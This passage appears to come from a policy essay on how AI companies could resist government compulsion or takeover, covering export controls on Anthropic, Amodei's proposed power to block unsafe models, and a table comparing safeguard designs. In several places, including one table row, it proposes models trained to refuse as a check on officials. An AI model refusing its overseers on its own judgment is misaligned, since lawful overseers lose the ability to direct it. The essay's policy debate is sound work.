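The case against designs meant to survive a takeover assumes that voters, through Congress and the courts, control the takeover. They had little control over this year's pressure on Anthropic. Congress did not vote on excluding the company from defence work or on the June export controls. Under those controls, officials ordered Anthropic to disable its most advanced models for all foreign nationals because users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to Insurance Journal. The Center for American Progress argues that the controls turned a secretive voluntary framework into licensing that was "voluntary" in name only.

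In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Mowshowitz thought a formal process for reviewing the biggest models would be good, and perhaps already necessary, if officials could not easily abuse it, but he feared that the White House would decide case by case instead.

Elections also correct an abuse only if voters learn about it in time. Forethought's *Policy ideas* notes that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to supervise government AI. It adds that as AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to refuse or slow down an unlawful order. Rulers have always needed soldiers and clerks, some of whom refused such orders. Amodei makes the same point about an automated drone army, and concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with full control of AI. He cites Anthropic's benefit trust as one check on companies.

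This argument protects the independence of the company he runs, but the danger does not depend on his motives. It is greatest when officials act secretly and under vague powers, which suggests a modest role for mission bodies. A trust that insists on a written order, a legal basis and time to ask a judge is checking that officials have the authority they claim, not overruling the voters. Once Congress has acted and the courts have agreed, the trust has a very weak democratic case for holding out.

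The exception is a government that ignores the courts or cancels elections. Certificates and contracts would be nearly useless against it, because they rely on judges to enforce them. AI models trained to refuse and employees unwilling to cooperate might still slow it down.

### Amodei's request for a power to block models

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would let the government block models deemed unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also calls for embedded evaluators, risk assessments and a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors.

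He had asked for a blocking power in June too, comparing it with the regulation of aircraft. The government would use it on the basis of third-party assessments, and only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. In the essay's acknowledgements he thanks Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, all trustees at the time, for comments on drafts. They may not have agreed with everything in it, but they evidently knew that the chief executive they helped to oversee wanted the government to have more power over the company.

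This is consistent with Anthropic's refusal in February. A power to block lets officials keep a model from the public, while an order to deliver gives them a model to use themselves. A federal regulator with only a blocking power also could not override a mission body, such as the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, that halted a release.

It would also answer much of the emergency objection, because officials who could stop a dangerous model within hours would have less need to take over the company that built it. This works only if the power covers models the company is using internally, since a model can do damage before it is released. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that it would be better to assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, than to rush an approval before release.

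Her suggestion would also make the power harder to abuse. Officials could threaten to block a new model unless the company dropped an unrelated safeguard, and that threat is strongest just before a launch. The Common Dreams opinion article, which proposes a federal licence for frontier developers, says that licensing must not be used to extract favours such as unrestricted military access. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* framework, published alongside the June essay, also warns against overly broad regulatory power. A statute could require published reasons and a fast appeal to a judge.

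The regulator would also need to be competent. OpenAI's framework, from around the same time, would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the framework reads like a list of obligations, though some steps have to come before others. A law that let officials block models before anyone could test them properly would invite the arbitrary decisions that Amodei says he wants to prevent.

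Representative Greg Casar and Sanders think a blocking power does not go far enough and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would leave the government no such system to seize, but it would not stop officials from taking over companies that built weaker ones.

### The designs compared

| Design | Compulsion order | Contract takeover | Acquisition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
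| Change-of-control clause | Has no effect, because ownership stays the same | Helps if it covers contracts that waive safeguards | Limits a buyer of shares, but Congress can cancel it |
| Mission body abroad | Cannot stop the American company from complying | Gives officials another group to persuade | Protects assets abroad, but gives the President new grounds to intervene |
| Split encryption key | Protects only models that nobody is using | Fails if the custodians agree to the deal | Protects only models that nobody is using |
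| Licence terms | A valid order can override them | Bind the agency, but the company may not detect a breach | The new owner can drop them |
| Published refusals trained into the model | Last until someone retrains the model | Last, but may cost the company the contract | Last until the new owner retrains the model |
| Outside parties who can sue | Can test whether the order is valid and how far it goes | Can enforce promises about notice and safeguards | Keep their claims after a merger, but Congress can override them |
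| Employee vote or resignation | Can slow new work, but not delivery of an existing model | Staff can press managers to refuse, or to accept | Costs the new owner expertise, but less as AI automates research |
| Mission, board and audit in a statute | Help only if the statute also limits such orders | Help if the statute also covers contracts | Bind the new managers until Congress changes the law |
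| Treaty body | Other members can outvote or delay the leading country within the project | Protects the project, but leaves its contractors dependent on it | Other members keep their votes, but the leading country can leave with what it holds |
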